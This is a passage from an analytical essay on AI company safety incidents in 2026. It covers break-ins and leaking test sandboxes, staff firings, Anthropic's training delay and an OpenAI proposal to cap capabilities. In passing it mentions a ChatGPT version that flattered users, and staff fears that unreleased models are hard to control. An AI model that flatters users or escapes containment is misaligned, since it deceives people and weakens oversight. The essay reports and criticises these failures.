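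This supports releasing products in steps, but it also widens the problem, because companies were learning by trial and error internally too. Trial and error works when people can see a failure, undo it and understand it before the next step. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of ChatGPT within days, but a break-in at another company can't be undone, and the public didn't learn about Google's and Anthropic's break-ins for months. The full reports on the Hugging Face attack came out about six weeks after it happened. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra roughly that long after GPT-6 Astra, and at that pace a company could easily launch its next model before it understood its last accident.

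Robinson's remedy also has a weakness. Nuclear plants and airports can design layers of protection because their engineers mostly know how reactors and aircraft fail. AI companies can copy the habits straight away (independent checks, someone with the power to say no, sealed test environments that outsiders have tried to break), but they'll have to discover much of the rest, some of it from things going wrong. The debate should therefore be about how large and how frequent the steps are. Robinson has the stronger case on that question, because the incidents of 2026 show that companies took new steps before they could reliably notice what had happened in the last one.

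### Three dismissals

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, at about the time it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over its researchers' concerns. Two of the three had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company gave no details of what the researchers had shared.

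The researchers called this a pretext. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him in his exit call of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and that he had never given away company secrets. Korbak wrote that OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter to the company's safety leaders, the three warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues more afraid to speak, and urged OpenAI to keep working with outside evaluators. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations and would keep its promise to bring in evaluators.

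The two accounts may be closer than they sound, since both sides seem to agree that the researchers were in contact with outsiders and disagree about whether the researchers overstepped. In a just culture, OpenAI could dismiss somebody who knowingly handed out secrets, but not somebody who made an honest misjudgement about what to tell a reviewer the company itself had invited. Reason's third technician also broke a procedure, and Reason blamed the technician's working conditions. If Korbak's job was to explain an attack to METR under rules that didn't make clear what he could say, the rules deserve attention first.

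Outsiders could settle much of this if they saw what the researchers sent and knew whether colleagues who sent similar things but criticised nobody kept their jobs. OpenAI may have legal reasons for saying so little about former staff. In a similar dispute in April 2024, it reportedly dismissed two researchers from Jan Leike's team over alleged leaks, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Safety researchers talk to outsiders more than most employees do and have more chances to break a confidentiality rule, so the earlier dismissals don't show that the later case was a pretext.

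Whoever is right, the people still at OpenAI have to decide what to tell METR next time. They know that two of the people who investigated the company's worst accident lost their jobs soon afterwards, partly over what they had said to outsiders. Unless OpenAI explains exactly what those two were not allowed to say, the cautious choice for an engineer is to say less, and I'd expect good employees to do so as much as bad ones.

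### Staff who talked to the press

By November, some employees were speaking out despite their fear. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who described a widening gap between how powerful the companies' unreleased models were and how well people could control them. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, some employees thought the companies could fix the problems, while others wanted them to stop training new models altogether. Several worried that executives had lost touch with the risks and would put profit first.

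The two dozen sources are self-selected and make up well under 1% of the staff of the two companies, one of which employs about 5,300 people. But few employees work closely with unreleased models, so the sources could be a fair share of those who do. It is not a good sign that they took their worries to a reporter, since people with a reporting channel they trust usually have less need to go to the press.

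OpenAI said it had added safety requirements that could slow future releases. Anthropic said it might hold models back even at a commercial cost, and that it had already delayed one model's training to improve security.

### Anthropic's six weeks

Six days later, Amodei (2026) published the details in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argued that the industry should "slow down enough to navigate it safely", though he still opposed stopping. For its next model, Anthropic had moved the start of pre-training (the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data) from November to January, and it would wait longer if it was not satisfied by then. Smaller research projects continued.

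Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was now moving more than 100 others. They are about 2% of its workforce but a larger share of the people who can train a model, and they include some senior team leaders. Anthropic had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

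Anthropic paused the general release of some new models until it had better software for spotting misuse, and limited its staff's use of another. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, also reports that METR, SecureBio and Accenture now have evaluators inside the company with much the same access as employees.

Amodei said that no incident or credible suspicion of one had prompted the delay. If so, the delay was the kind of precaution that pessimists think companies don't take. But it came four months after Anthropic discovered its own break-ins, so it can't show what the company would have done if the break-ins had never happened.

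Tech Trenches argues that outsiders can't check any of this, because only Anthropic knew the original date, only Anthropic will know when training starts, and Anthropic decides when it is satisfied. Tech Trenches also points out that the company launched two new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

Tech Trenches also supplies some of the best evidence for believing Anthropic. In its prospectus of 26 October, the company had already disclosed that it had delayed pre-training by more than a month, and had listed this among the risks to investors. The delay is probably real, because a false statement in a prospectus could bring lawsuits and a company seeking investment has little obvious reason to invent a delay. It is harder to judge how much the delay hurt the company. Leading American AI companies are often only a few months apart, so six weeks could use up about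 half of a three-month lead, but sales of existing models continue as before.

Anthropic will also try voluntarily waiting 14 days before it uses a new model to help build a better one. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, roughly four to six times as long. He would presumably answer that a company can't wait three months alone. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomes Amodei's essay but thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress and an agreement with China. Six weeks is very little compared with that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, credits Anthropic with sometimes making sacrifices to do the right thing, but adds that at other times it doesn't, or has no choice.

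### Can the companies watch one another?

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits on how far AI may outstrip human abilities. Before passing each one, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. They wrote that the September pause had come at a "real competitive cost", as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports, and that OpenAI makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals are equally careful.

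They suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ to the n words that actually come next, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that gives one word a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing between four equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity means a better model. The measure is precise and takes few resources to calculate, and Amodei welcomed it. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that it is hard to compare between companies and misses the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. OpenAI also calculates its figures on its own private code, so nobody else can verify them. Diario TI adds that the proposal doesn't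 settle who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that didn't comply.

Those gaps matter for the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up. The nuclear operators' version relies on inspections, insurance premiums and a regulator, and an AI body that only wrote standards would have none of these. It could still help quite soon by collecting accounts of break-ins and failed test environments from its members and sharing them in confidence. In 2026 each company seems to have learned that its sealed environments leaked either on its own or from the newspapers. If Google knew about its leak in May, a warning then might have spared Hugging Face in July.

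Governments have also put pressure on the companies, but so far have forced them to do little. In September the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising to police themselves. Johnson reports that voters' anger about AI helped shape the midterm elections in November, and that the new Democratic majority in the House of Representatives has called AI regulation a top priority. Amodei wants regulators to be able to block training and internal use as well as sales. Journalists have probably had a more direct effect than any of these, since Google's incidents became public only through a newspaper.

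### Small harms and a short time

These incidents did far less damage than the accidents that reformed other industries. The loss of *Thresher* and the ValuJet crash each killed more than 100 people, and Three Mile Island destroyed a reactor and frightened the country. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the quarter in which it disclosed its break-ins, so most of its customers evidently stayed. If AI companies learn as little from small failures as people in coal mining and rocketry did, the lessons of 2026 may not last. But airlines did learn from near misses when the danger was easy to see, as it was in 2026.

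It is also far too early to tell, because less than five months have passed since the attack on Hugging Face. If a company had no further break-ins in October and November, its true rate could still be as high as 1.5 break-ins a month by the rule of three. Coal mines stayed careful for a couple of years after a death before slipping back, and NASA flew safely for 17 years between its two shuttle disasters.

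Anthropic's next decision is due in January. If the company starts training on time, outsiders won't know whether it met its own standard or got tired of waiting, unless the evaluators now working inside it are free to tell them.
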